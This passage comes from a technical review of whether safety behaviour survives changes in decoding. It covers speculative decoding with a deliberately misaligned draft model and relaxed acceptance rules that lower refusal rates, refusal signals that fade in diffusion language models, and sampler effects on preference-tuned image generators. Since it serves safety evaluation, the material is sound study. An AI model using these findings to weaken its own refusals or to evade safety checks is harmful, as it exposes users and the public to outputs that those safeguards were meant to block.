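In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) checked whether the guarantee holds in working software. He had each target model answer the same prompts with and without a draft model, then compared the texts and their safety labels. The 953 prompts included 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, 120 jailbreak prompts, 198 questions about bias and 50 about truthfulness. The rest tested general knowledge and science. He ran three pairs of Llama and Qwen models in vLLM, with targets of up to 3 billion parameters.

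With the strict acceptance setting, 2,592 of 2,859 pairs of answers (90.66%) were identical byte for byte. Only ten of the other 267 pairs had different safety labels. AdvBench refusal rates were the same with and without a draft, at 79%, 97% and 98% for the three targets.

Kadadekar then built a deliberately misaligned draft model. He preference-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 12,800 pairs of answers with the labels reversed, so that it learned to prefer the harmful ones. Its refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 93% to 2% when run on its own. But when it drafted for the normal 3-billion-parameter target, all 4,006 outputs were identical to those with the original draft model. Using a draft model quantized to 4 bits also made no difference.

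The proof predicts this result at temperature zero, so the experiment mainly tests the software. The 4,006 outputs come from the same 953 prompts, repeated under different settings. Acceptance rates would be a useful check, because the target model should reject more tokens from the misaligned draft model. If the rate did not fall, the software might still have been using the original draft model.

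Another experiment switched the number format from FP16 to BF16. The paper's abstract reports that this changed 36% to 53% of output bytes, but the detailed results give those figures as the share of outputs that stayed identical, which would mean that 47% to 64% of outputs changed. The largest change in any safety rate was only 2.7 percentage points, on the jailbreak prompts. Because this experiment compared number formats, it is better evidence about rounding than about speculative decoding.

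### What an equivalence test can establish

If an ordinary significance test finds no difference between two rates, that doesn't show they are equal, because the sample may be too small to detect a difference. In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses a margin, here 3 percentage points, and tries to rule out both a rise and a fall of at least that size. This procedure, called "two one-sided tests", succeeds at the usual 5% level only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

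Two procedures can have equal refusal rates and still fail the test. If a model refuses 79 of 100 prompts under each procedure, and the two sets of prompts are independent, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9.5 to +9.5 points. Fitting it inside a 3-point margin would take about 1,000 prompts per procedure. Using the same prompts for both makes the test much more precise. If only two of 100 labels change, one in each direction, the interval is about ±2.3 points and the test passes.

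Kadadekar reports that 25 of 27 comparisons in the main experiment passed. In the other two, which tested knowledge, the rates were identical but too extreme for the interval formula to work.

The paper also lists all nine BF16 comparisons as passes, including the 2.7-point change, which can't have passed a true equivalence test. That change was only 0.3 points below the 3-point margin, so even if every changed label had moved in the same direction, the test would have needed about 7,900 prompts to make the confidence interval narrow enough. There were 120 jailbreak prompts. "Pass" here probably means only that the observed difference was below 3 points.

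The number of changed labels is better evidence. With vLLM's other acceptance setting, labels differed on only two to four of the 953 prompts for each pair of models. Even if all four had changed in the same direction, the 90% interval would stay within one point of zero. This supports equivalence across the whole set of prompts, though a change confined to one small category could be larger. Kadadekar estimates that the smallest difference that could be reliably detected for a single pair of models is 7.4 to 8.3 points, but this estimate doesn't seem to include the precision gained by comparing labels prompt by prompt.

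His other criterion uses Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two rates and gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100%. He chose a cutoff of 0.1 after seeing that the largest value for AdvBench refusals was 0.024, and he acknowledges that this is a weakness. The BF16 change on jailbreak prompts gave a larger value, 0.054, but this is still below 0.1, and the conclusion would be the same with the conventional cutoff of 0.2.

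The study covers one serving system and two model families. Kadadekar also tested a 70-billion-parameter target with an 8-billion-parameter draft. The pair refused 83.9% of the time on AdvBench, but he did not run the target alone for comparison. He tested nothing above temperature zero, and his survey of other work found no paired safety measurements of ordinary speculative decoding. The proof covers every temperature, so the missing measurements matter most for detecting software errors and for systems that relax the acceptance rule.

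### How relaxed rules let the draft through

To accept more drafted tokens, *Hibana* (2026) raises the acceptance probability to min(1, eˢp(x)/q(x)), where s = 0 gives the exact rule. At s = 0.5, the system in the earlier example accepts a compliant opening 24% of the time instead of 14%, so the refusal rate falls from 90% to 83.5%.

This rule limits the damage a bad draft can do. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) derives the resulting distribution, in which no token is more than eˢ times as likely as under the target, or 1.65 times at s = 0.5. If four tokens in a row determine whether the model complies, compliance can become at most 7.4 times as likely, so a 1% rate could rise to 7.4%. *Hibana* also limits the relaxation to tokens whose probability is close enough to that of the target's top choice. A narrow margin would exclude the compliant opening in the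 example and keep the refusal rate at 90%.

Typical acceptance, which Cai and colleagues introduced, doesn't compare the two models' probabilities at all. It accepts a drafted token whenever

p(x) > min(ε, δ exp(−H)),

where H is the entropy of the target's distribution, a measure of its uncertainty, and ε and δ are thresholds. Cai and colleagues argue that users raise the temperature to get more varied answers, so a system doesn't need to match the target's distribution exactly. Any token that the target finds plausible should do.

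*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* shows that the output then follows the draft model's distribution, restricted to tokens whose probability under the target model is above the threshold. The table applies several rules to the same example, with δ set to the square root of ε, following Cai and colleagues.

| Acceptance rule | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Exact | 90% |
| Raised acceptance probability, s = 0.5 | 83.5% |
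| Equal mixture of target and draft | 60% |
| Typical acceptance, ε = 0.09 | 30% |
| Typical acceptance, ε = 0.25 | 100% |

With ε at 0.09, the compliant opening is just above the threshold, so the refusal rate drops to the draft's 30%. With ε at 0.25, only the refusal is allowed. Medusa gives some protection because it always takes the first token of each round from the target by greedy decoding. The draft therefore cannot choose the first token of an answer, though it can still influence the next few.

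At temperature zero, typical acceptance becomes greedy decoding, because only the top token has any probability. Kadadekar's experiments therefore couldn't have revealed the effects of typical acceptance. vLLM's second acceptance setting, which he calls typical acceptance, was probably a different method, because bedeks describes it as using the draft model's probabilities, as the exact rule does.

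Other relaxed rules can change even greedy answers. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) describes one from NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM software, which accepts a token if its probability is more than a set fraction of the top token's. Suppose the fraction is 0.8 and the target model gives refusal 55% and compliance 45%. Strict greedy decoding always refuses, but the relaxed rule accepts compliance whenever the draft model proposes it, because 45% is above the threshold of 44% (0.8 × 55%). Modular's *SpeculativeConfig* lists a relaxed option, off by default, for the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

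### What relaxed rules do in practice

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of measurements in *Acceptance Is Not Speed*. They added five relaxed acceptance rules to vLLM, which had none, and tested them at temperature 1 with 12 combinations of target and draft on six benchmarks. At the loosest settings, the system accepted 1.34 times as many tokens per round on average, but the answers became 1.54 times as long. Accuracy fell by at least two points in 198 of 300 comparisons. In one of the worst cases, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 70% to 23%.

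Wang, Xu and colleagues also recorded which tokens were accepted only because each rule was relaxed. For four of the five rules, the target model had given these tokens a median probability of 1% to 9%. A compliant opening to a prompt that the target usually refuses could easily have a probability in that range. The fifth rule mostly accepted the target's first or second choice and lowered accuracy by only half a point on average.

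The choice of draft also affected the output, which is impossible under the exact rule. Llama 3.1 8B's answers became 3.3 times as long on average with one draft and 1.1 times as long with another. *Hydra* (2024) similarly reports that, under typical acceptance, its system needed a better draft to match the original model's quality on writing and role-play.

Comparisons that ignore truncation can hide these losses. Typical acceptance excludes unlikely tokens, and this alone can improve accuracy. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* separates the two effects for Llama 3.1 8B by applying the same truncation with an exact acceptance rule. The table gives the scores in percent.

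| Benchmark | Exact rule | Exact rule, same truncation | Typical acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 73.2 | 76.1 | 69.8 |
| Programming | 59.3 | 62.2 | 56.9 |
| Multilingual knowledge | 35.5 | 36.7 | 27.9 |
| Tool use | 86.0 | 86.3 | 81.4 |

Rules that limit how far the draft can raise a token's probability seem to do better. In a programming test with a different pair of models, a mixture of target and draft scored about 75% with such a limit and between 50% and 66% without one, though fewer tokens were accepted per round with the limit. *Hibana* found no clear loss of accuracy at s = 0.5, with 26% to 43% more tokens accepted per round.

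There is less evidence on preference-tuned quality. Cai and colleagues found that typical acceptance with a high enough threshold could match ordinary sampling on writing and role-play, as scored by a judge model. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on open-ended conversation, where it scored between 3.0 and 7.2 out of 10, depending on the relaxed rule. The highest score came from the rule that mostly kept to the target model's top choices.

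### Drafts that make answers safer

Some systems deliberately let the draft model influence the answer. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, use a small model trained to return to a refusal even partway through a compliant answer. They combine its probabilities with those of a larger model that lacks this training, which avoids having to fine-tune the larger model.

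Combining the models in fixed proportions worked badly, because giving the small model enough weight to improve safety also made the system much worse at mathematics. Wang, Zhu and Cheng therefore adjust the method according to how often the system accepts the small model's tokens, measured over groups of seven tokens. A high acceptance rate suggests that the request is harmless, so the system chooses among tokens that both models rank highly, or relies on the large model if none of its top choices are among them. When the rate is low, the system chooses from either model's top tokens, which keeps the small model's refusals available.

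Kadadekar calculated the effect from the published results on harmful requests and found values of Cohen's h between 0.53 and 1.30. For a model that refused half of such requests, these would correspond to refusal rates of about 75% and 98%. The combined system is meant to differ from the large model, so tests of the large model alone can't establish how safe or helpful the combined system is. The outcome also depends on how the small model was trained, since an unsafe small model could weaken refusals in the same way.

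## Do diffusion language models stay aligned when the step count or decoding order changes?

Changing the step count or the decoding order can affect how biased a diffusion language model's answers are, and training that lowers the bias at one setting can fail to lower it at another. In the most direct test so far, refusals of plainly harmful requests persisted under all six decoding orders tested. Almost nothing is known about how the step count alone affects refusals.

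### How the model writes

A masked diffusion language model starts with the prompt followed by a fixed number of masked positions, for example 256. At each step, the model computes a probability distribution over tokens for every masked position. The decoder picks a candidate token for each position, commits some of the candidates, and masks the rest again. This repeats until no masks remain, with each new round of predictions taking the committed tokens into account. In the usual versions, a committed token never changes.

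The step count, the remasking strategy and the block length control this process. The step count determines how many tokens the decoder commits at a time, so filling 256 positions in 64 steps means committing four per step. Low-confidence remasking commits the most probable candidates, entropy remasking chooses the positions where the model is least uncertain, and random remasking ignores the probabilities. With a block length of 32, the decoder finishes the first 32 positions before it starts on the next 32, and with blocks of one it writes from left to right.

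Fine-tuning can itself make a model depend on these settings. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), which introduced LLaDA, reports that the model worked about equally well with and without blocks before fine-tuning, but after instruction tuning it did much worse without them under low-confidence remasking. The fine-tuning data contained many end-of-text tokens, so without blocks the decoder put too many of them in its answers. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in Dream, another diffusion model. Many of Dream's stories stopped after a few words until the researchers made the decoder leave end-of-text tokens to the last step.

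### Tokens committed together can conflict

Suppose an answer opens with two words. The table shows the probability the model assigns to each opening and how often each appears if the decoder draws both words in the same step at temperature 1.

| Opening | Model's probability | Both words drawn together |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here" | 35% | 21% |
| "Sure, but" | 25% | 39% |
| "Sorry, but" | 40% | 26% |
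| "Sorry, here" | 0% | 14% |

Drawing one word at a time gives the probabilities in the first column, whichever word is drawn first, because the second draw depends on the first. Drawing both at once makes the draws independent. The first word is "Sure" 60% of the time and the second is "but" 65% of the time, so "Sure, but" appears in 0.6 × 0.65 = 39% of answers. The refusal becomes much rarer, and an opening with zero probability under the model appears 14% of the time. Halving the number of steps therefore changes the output distribution as well as the speed. Exact speculative decoding also produces several tokens at once, but it includes a correction for this that ordinary diffusion decoding lacks.

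Under greedy decoding, order matters even with one token per step. If the decoder fills in the first word first, it chooses "Sure" (60%) and then "here" (58%), so the model complies. If it fills in the second word first, it chooses "but" (65%) and then "Sorry" (62%), so the model refuses. If it fills in both at once, it produces "Sure, but", the least likely of the three possible openings. The probabilities come from Che and colleagues, who use them to show that order matters at temperatures other than 1.

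Tokens chosen at the same time rarely conflict when the model is nearly certain of each one. If two tokens each have a probability of at least 99%, the probability of the pair is at least 98%. Many decoders therefore commit several tokens at once only when each one passes a confidence threshold. Studies of these decoders mostly measure accuracy. For example, the decoder in *Measured Coupling for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) scored 37.1% on a mathematics test with Dream, against 37.9% for a standard parallel decoder that needed many more steps. Such results don't show whether bias or refusals also changed.

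### Bias at 24 settings

Saito and colleagues measured bias in LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B under 24 combinations of block length (8, 32 or 128), remasking strategy (two per model) and tokens per step (1, 2, 4 or 8). They used 10,000 questions from an open-ended version of the BBQ bias test. Half of the questions leave out the information needed to answer, and for these the bias score is

(stereotyped answers − anti-stereotyped answers) / all answers.

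The score is 0 if the model favours neither person and 1 if it always follows the stereotype. The table shows the range for each model.

| Model | One token per step | All 24 settings |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 0.121–0.126 | 0.095–0.153 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.123–0.138 | 0.111–0.157 |
| Dream-7B | 0.086–0.187 | 0.000–0.320 |

For every model, the highest bias score is more than 40% above the lowest. But for LLaDA-8B, almost all of the variation comes from committing several tokens at once. At one token per step, its bias hardly depends on the block length or the remasking strategy.

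Some of the variation in bias scores at higher speeds may come from excluded answers, because the score leaves out any answer that doesn't follow the fixed format the prompt asked for. With low-confidence remasking, LLaDA-8B failed to follow the format in at most 0.4% of answers at one token per step. At eight tokens per step, the rate was between 10.5% and 33.3%, depending on the other settings. Dream's score of zero comes from settings where 99.6% of answers didn't follow the format. LLaDA-8B's highest score, 0.153, leaves out 15.4% of answers. If those had favoured neither person, the score would have been 0.129.

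LLaDA-8B gives a cleaner comparison at two tokens per step with blocks of 128, because about 5% of answers failed under each remasking strategy. The bias score was 0.111 with low-confidence remasking and 0.150 with random remasking. With about 5,000 ambiguous questions, chance would rarely produce a difference above 0.02, so the decoding order probably affected the bias.

The ranking of the three models also depends on the decoding order. At one token per step with blocks of 128, Dream was the least biased with entropy remasking, at 0.089, and the most biased in random order, at 0.187. Neither LLaDA model's score moved by more than 0.01 between its two strategies. Dream failed to follow the format in 7.5% of its random-order answers. Even if all of these missing answers had gone against the stereotype, its score would have been about 0.10, so they alone are unlikely to explain why its bias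 doubled, though they could have affected its rank.

### Debiasing at one setting and at others

Saito and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by training the models in two ways on another 10,000 questions. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models the correct final answers. In self-distillation, each model wrote its own answers, and training moved its early predictions closer to those the original model made later in the same answer, when more of the text was in place.

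They repeated both with each of three fairness penalties, which push the model to give equal probabilities to words for contrasting groups, such as "man" and "woman". The first is the absolute difference between the logarithms of two words' probabilities, so a pair at 6% and 2% has a penalty of 1.1. The second uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the probabilities within a group of words are from equal. The third is the variance of the logarithms of those probabilities. The second and third penalties also used a list of 159 groups of related words.

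At LLaDA-8B's default setting, supervised fine-tuning lowered the bias score from 0.123 to 0.015, and self-distillation lowered it to 0.064. The next table shows the range of scores across all 24 settings, with the variance penalty as an example, and the highest share of answers that did not follow the format.

| Training | LLaDA-8B bias | Most failures | LLaDA-1.5 bias | Most failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
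| None | 0.10–0.15 | 33% | 0.11–0.16 | 30% |
| Supervised | 0.01–0.17 | 41% | 0.01–0.07 | 17% |
| Supervised, with penalty | 0.00–0.06 | 13% | 0.02–0.25 | 60% |
| Self-distillation | 0.05–0.12 | 20% | 0.07–0.13 | 14% |
| Self-distillation, with penalty | 0.03–0.06 | 18% | 0.03–0.07 | 13% |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered LLaDA-8B's average bias but made it vary much more across decoding settings. With a block length of 8 and 8 tokens per step, the bias score rose from 0.130 to 0.169, although it fell at every other setting. Adding the variance penalty narrowed the range for LLaDA-8B but greatly widened it for LLaDA-1.5. When combined with self-distillation, the same penalty reduced both bias and its range in both models. The Jensen–Shannon penalty with self-distillation reduced bias further, to between 0.01 and 0.04 for LLaDA-8B and between 0.01 and 0.06 for LLaDA-1.5.

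The widest ranges come from settings where many answers didn't follow the required format. LLaDA-8B's score of 0.17 after supervised fine-tuning excludes 41% of answers, and LLaDA-1.5's score of 0.25 excludes 60%. At one token per step, where almost every answer followed the format, supervised fine-tuning without a penalty kept both models at or below 0.023 for every block length and remasking strategy. The LLaDA models' debiasing therefore survived changes in decoding order and became unreliable mainly when they decoded many tokens per step.

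Dream is a clearer example of debiasing that did not survive a change in decoding order. After supervised fine-tuning with the variance penalty, its bias score was zero with entropy remasking, one token per step and blocks of 8. With random remasking at the same block length and speed, the score was 0.289, compared with 0.179 before training. About 9% of the random-order answers did not follow the format, but counting them all as going against the stereotype would still leave the score at about 0.17.

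Self-distillation also lowered LLaDA-8B's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems to 71.8%, while supervised fine-tuning left it at about 75%. Saito and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

### When the decoder favours the likelier word

Some remasking strategies distort the model's probabilities even at one token per step. LLaDA's default decoder draws a candidate for every masked position and commits the candidates with the highest probabilities. It can draw an unlikely token, but will often mask that position again and redraw. Che and colleagues call this "peeking", because the drawn tokens affect which positions the decoder commits.

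Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40% at some position. The decoder commits "he" 46% of the times it draws it, and "she" only 20%. In each step, it then writes "he" with probability 0.6 × 0.46 = 0.276 and "she" with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Otherwise it tries again in the next step. If the surrounding text doesn't change the probabilities, "she" ends up in only 22% of texts. In general, the final odds between two tokens v and w are

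[q(v)/q(w)] × [a(v)/a(w)],

where q is the probability of drawing a token and a is the probability of committing it once drawn. Che and colleagues estimate the second ratio at about 2.3 for LLaDA, as in this example, and about 50 for an optional peeking rule in Dream. A decoder that chooses positions without regard to the drawn tokens has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds alone.

To measure the effect, they had LLaDA and Dream write short stories about people in 60 occupations, with 20 stories for each of 180 prompts. They estimated each model's probability of a female protagonist from its predictions before it wrote anything. These estimates closely matched the stories the models wrote when sampling one token at a time at temperature 1 without peeking, with rank correlations of 0.97 for LLaDA and 0.95 for Dream.

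LLaDA assigned a 66% probability to a female manager, but only 21% of the stories from its default decoder had one. This is an extreme case, since the curve that Che and colleagues fitted to all the prompts would predict about 60%.

The slope of that curve measures how much the decoder exaggerates the model's odds. At a slope of 1, the stories follow the model's probabilities, while a slope of 2 squares the odds and turns a 60% majority into 69%. The table gives LLaDA's slopes at two tokens per step without truncation.

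| Temperature | With peeking | Without peeking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.44 |
| 0.7 | 1.78 | 1.16 |
| 1.0 | 1.73 | 0.76 |
| 1.3 | 1.43 | 0.57 |

With peeking, raising the temperature has much less effect, because the decoder draws more unlikely words but then rejects them. At temperature 1.3, only 38% of the committed tokens differed from the model's top choice, compared with 90% without peeking. Turning peeking off and raising the temperature isn't a good solution either, because at temperature 1 a judge model rated the stories' fluency at only 1.7 out of 5, and 87% of them contained Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

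Decoding order has a separate effect. Among prompts where LLaDA's own probability of a woman was between 40% and 60%, the share of male protagonists rose from 55% at one token per step to 80% at four. To find out why, Che and colleagues stopped some stories just before the first gendered word and finished them all in random order. Stories begun in order of confidence had male protagonists 69% of the time, compared with 49% for those begun in random order. The high-confidence words that the decoder committed first had apparently made a man more likely before any pronoun appeared. Faster decoding also reduced fluency, at least without peeking, from 5.0 at one token per step to 1.7 at four, so the high-speed stories are less representative of a usable system.

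Che and colleagues propose fork-first sampling, which chooses the protagonist's gender before the model writes anything else. The method uses the model's initial predictions to find the position most likely to hold the protagonist's pronoun. It then draws a gender, either from the model's own probabilities or from a chosen target such as 50–50, and places the pronoun there. An ordinary decoder fills in the rest. This brought both models within 1.4 percentage points of an even split, and at least 98% of stories kept the chosen gender. Even at four tokens per step, the male share on the balanced prompts was 51% to 52%. The method adds one extra pass through the model, about 2% of the computation for a story written in 48 steps, and it also improved fluency.

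To use fork-first sampling, a developer must know in advance which choice matters and which single tokens express it. Che and colleagues tested it on pronouns and multiple-choice opinion questions, but not on refusals. On 14% to 16% of the opinion questions, peeking without truncation at temperature 1 had produced almost always the same answer. If a refusal depends on one token, the same formula suggests that peeking would make the majority response more common. With a ratio of 2.3, a 60% chance of refusal would become 78%, and a 40% chance would become 22%.

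### Refusals that appear but don't last

In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tracked refusals through the denoising steps of LLaDA and Dream. The words "sorry" and "can't" most often became the top candidate for a position within the first 8% of steps. They also appeared within the first 2% to 8% of positions in the answer.

The researchers then compared safe and unsafe answers to harmful prompts. They counted a refusal signal if a refusal-related token was ever the top candidate at one of the first 16 positions, and measured how many steps in a row the signal lasted.

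| Answers | Had a refusal signal | Committed a refusal token | Average duration in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2.0% | 4.9 |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 |

Unsafe answers rarely commit a refusal token, as expected, since answers that do are usually refusals. It is more informative that nearly all unsafe answers had a refusal signal at some point. Wang and colleagues conclude that these models often fail because the signal fades, not because it never appears.

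Their measure may exaggerate how close the models came to refusing. Dream's list of refusal-related tokens includes "really", "Important" and "information", which can appear in many kinds of answer. The researchers removed tokens that were also common in answers to harmless prompts, but those prompts were programming tasks. Some of the remaining tokens might therefore reflect a sensitive topic more than a refusal.

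In another experiment, Wang and colleagues committed "sorry" or "can't" at a chosen step if it was already the top candidate at some position. Doing this in the first few steps made unsafe answers less common, but by steps 16 to 32 it had little effect. It's hard to predict what a lower step count would do. Committing more tokens in each early step could preserve a brief refusal signal, or it could fix competing words before the signal is strong enough.

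### Remedies in the decoder

Wang and colleagues' remedy, called refusal-aware early commitment, commits a refusal token before its signal fades. It applies only to the first few steps and positions. At each position, it adds up the probabilities of refusal-related tokens and compares the sum with a threshold and with the corresponding sum for words that suggest compliance, such as "Sure". It also checks that a refusal token is among the model's leading candidates. If a position passes all three checks for three steps in a row, the decoder commits the most likely refusal token. The model needs no further training.

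The table shows the share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers, along with accuracy on two ordinary tasks.

| Test | LLaDA, before | LLaDA, after | Dream, before | Dream, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, unsafe | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| JailbreakBench, unsafe | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench, unsafe | 28.8% | 23.3% | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| School mathematics, correct | 54.7% | 54.4% | 29.3% | 29.1% |
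| News classification, correct | 82.3% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 87.3% |

The clearest improvement is on HarmBench, where both models had more room to improve. LLaDA did slightly worse on StrongREJECT, giving one more unsafe answer out of 313. Accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point, but the accuracy tests used mathematics problems and news articles, which rarely resemble harmful requests. They could therefore miss an increase in refusals of harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

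Other remedies intervene at other points in the process. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, compare the partly written text with a set of unsafe examples and shift the model's predictions away from them. They found that 500 to 1,000 examples gave nearly the full benefit. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, use a small classifier to check the first block, then mask and rewrite it if it looks unsafe. Their main tests used only one setting (128 tokens, 128 steps and blocks of 32), so they don't show whether the protection holds at higher speeds.

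A defence that changes the decoding order can make one model safer and another less safe. In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) found that choosing positions more randomly made LLaDA safer on adversarial prompts but reduced the quality of its text. Their method therefore adds randomness mainly in the early steps, and checks and repairs finished blocks. When Lee and colleagues tested the method on one set of adversarial prompts, LLaDA's rate of unsafe answers fell from 41.4% to 33.5%, while Dream's rose from 18.5% to 42.2%.

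### Direct tests of refusals

Few experiments have measured how a diffusion model's response to ordinary harmful requests changes with its decoding settings. The closest is *TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5, LLaDA-MoE and Dream under six decoding orders, including left to right, right to left, random and three based on confidence. It used greedy decoding with 256 tokens and 256 steps, so the models committed one token per step.

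Averaged over the four models, at most 2% of answers to plain harmful requests were harmful under any decoding order. Block lengths from 16 to 128 also made little difference. These rates measure harmful answers, not refusals, and an incoherent answer can count as harmless. Random order had low rates on prompts designed to weaken safety, and Mo and colleagues attribute some of these to poorer text.

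Decoding order mattered much more for privacy. The models were told to act as database managers and then asked for sensitive personal information. On average across models, they disclosed it in 53.8% of cases when decoding in random order, 51.2% from left to right, 42.0% with the highest-confidence tokens first, and 23.0% from right to left. A model can therefore keep refusing openly harmful requests under a new decoding order while another trained behaviour changes considerably.

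Mo and colleagues also varied the length of the answer. The share of harmful answers to plain requests rose from about 1% at 128 or 256 tokens to about 14% at 1,024. They suggest that longer answers give the model more chances to drift into unsafe content. Decoding more tokens per step might also have contributed. If they kept the step count at its default of 256, the model decoded four tokens per step at 1,024 tokens, compared with one at 256. Repeating the test at 1,024 tokens with both 256 and 1,024 steps would separate the two explanations.

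## Do preference-tuned image generators keep their gains under another sampler?

In the few published tests, image generators tuned for human preference have kept most of their gains under a different sampler. Training often uses a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, while deployed generators usually run without added noise. In theory, one schedule of training noise makes the tuned model work with any sampler. In practice, a small gap between samplers remains, and sampling with noise in very few steps can remove almost all of the gain.

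### Two ways to sample from one model

A diffusion image generator learns from real images mixed with noise. Time t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished image), and in the simplest version a partly finished image x is t parts image and 1 − t parts noise. The sampler can compute the score s(x, t) from the network's output. The score is the gradient of log p, where p is the distribution of partly finished images at time t, so it points in the direction that raises the probability of x fastest.

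The sampler starts from pure noise and follows an equation that Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, give for a wide family of generators. In the simplest version it is

dx = [x/t + ((1 − t)/t + σ²/2) s(x, t)] dt + σ dB,

where dB is a small random disturbance and σ, which can vary over time, sets its size. If σ is zero, this is an ordinary differential equation (ODE), and the starting noise completely determines the image. Otherwise it is a stochastic differential equation (SDE), and the same starting noise can lead to many different images.

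Before fine-tuning, both samplers produce the same distribution of images. The noise spreads the half-finished images out, while the extra σ²/2 weight on the score pulls them back towards more probable ones. The noise changes the density p at a rate of ½σ²∇·(∇p), and the extra pull changes it at a rate of −½σ²∇·(s p). The score s is ∇p/p, so s p equals ∇p and the two effects cancel.

Reinforcement learning uses a stochastic sampler because it needs varied images for the same prompt to find out which ones earn a higher reward. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* that developers prefer deterministic sampling for deployment because it is more consistent and needs less computation.

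### How tuning can break the equality

The cancellation works only if the network still gives the score of the distribution at each intermediate time. Preference tuning rewards finished images, and Sheng and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't directly constrain the network at intermediate times. The tuned network can therefore produce good images with the training sampler even if its intermediate outputs aren't true scores.

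A one-dimensional example shows how the same tuned weights can give different distributions under different samplers. Suppose the half-finished values follow a bell curve with variance 1, so the score at x is −x. If we leave aside the motion that both samplers share, the disturbances balance the extra pull and the variance stays at 1. If tuning changes the network's output to −2x, the pull doubles but the disturbances stay the same size, so with enough noise the variance shrinks towards ½. With no noise there is no extra pull, so the variance stays at 1.

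### The influence of the starting noise

Image generators have another problem that language models don't. The usual target of preference tuning is the same for both, proportional to p_ref(x) exp(r(x)), with the penalty strength β now included in the reward r. In an image generator, the usual penalty compares the tuned and original models from the same starting noise, and tuning can't change how often each starting noise occurs. If x₀ is the starting noise and x₁ the finished image, ideal training leads to

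p\*(x₀, x₁) = p_ref(x₀, x₁) exp(r(x₁)) / E_ref[exp(r(x₁)) | x₀].

The denominator is the average of exp(r) over the images the original model makes from x₀. Dividing by it gives less weight to starting noises that already lead to good images, which biases the result away from the intended distribution.

Suppose there are only two starting noises, A and B, and half of the original model's images are good. A good image has exp(r) = 4 and any other has exp(r) = 1, so 80% of the images in the intended distribution are good. The table shows the share of good images for three degrees of dependence on the starting noise.

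| Dependence on the starting noise | Before tuning, A and B | After tuning, A and B | After tuning, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (σ = 0) | 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% | 50% |
| Partial | 80% and 20% | 94% and 50% | 72% |
| None | 50% and 50% | 80% and 80% | 80% |

Tuning under this penalty changes nothing when sampling is deterministic. Methods without the penalty can still tune a deterministic sampler, but they need another way to keep the model close to the original, such as stopping early.

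### The memoryless schedule

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call a noise schedule memoryless if the finished image is independent of the starting noise. The denominator above is then the same for every x₀, and the bias disappears. In the simplest version of the generator, their memoryless schedule is

σ² = 2(1 − t)/t.

It adds enough noise near the start to erase the starting point, and almost none near the end. σ² is 198 at t = 0.01, 2 at t = 0.5, and about 0.02 at t = 0.99.

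They prove in their main theorem that if ideal training uses this schedule, the tuned model produces the intended distribution when sampled with any noise schedule, including one with no noise. They also prove that no other training schedule guarantees this.

Running the sampler backwards shows why. With the memoryless schedule, the original sampler in reverse is the process that turns images into noise, and this process is the same whatever the images are. Ideal tuning multiplies the probability of each path by exp(r) for its finished image, up to a constant, and changes nothing else. The tuned sampler in reverse therefore starts from the reweighted images and adds noise in the same way. The tuned network is then the score of the reweighted images with noise added, so the cancellation holds again and σ can take any value.

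With other schedules, the reverse process contains an extra term that depends on the original images. Some schedules with even more noise also remove the influence of the starting point, so random sampling would still produce the intended distribution. But the tuned network would not generally be a score, and its results might not carry over to a deterministic sampler.

The theorem assumes that the original network gives the exact score, that the sampler takes infinitely small steps, and that training finds the exact optimum of the reward minus the Kullback–Leibler penalty. Real systems only approximate these conditions, and the schedule needs a small adjustment to avoid division by zero. The theorem also doesn't cover classifier-free guidance, a common technique that exaggerates the prompt's influence, because it is unclear what distribution a guided model samples from.

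### A test of the theorem at different step counts

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tuned a text-to-image model to score well on ImageReward, a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained with the memoryless schedule and 40 steps, then sampled from the original and tuned models at other step counts, both with memoryless noise and without noise. The table gives average ImageReward scores, with the tuned model's scores averaged over three training runs.

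| Steps | Original, random | Original, deterministic | Tuned, random | Tuned, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.28 | −1.39 | −2.10 | 0.61 |
| 40 | −1.38 | −0.92 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 100 | −0.88 | −0.88 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 200 | −0.85 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

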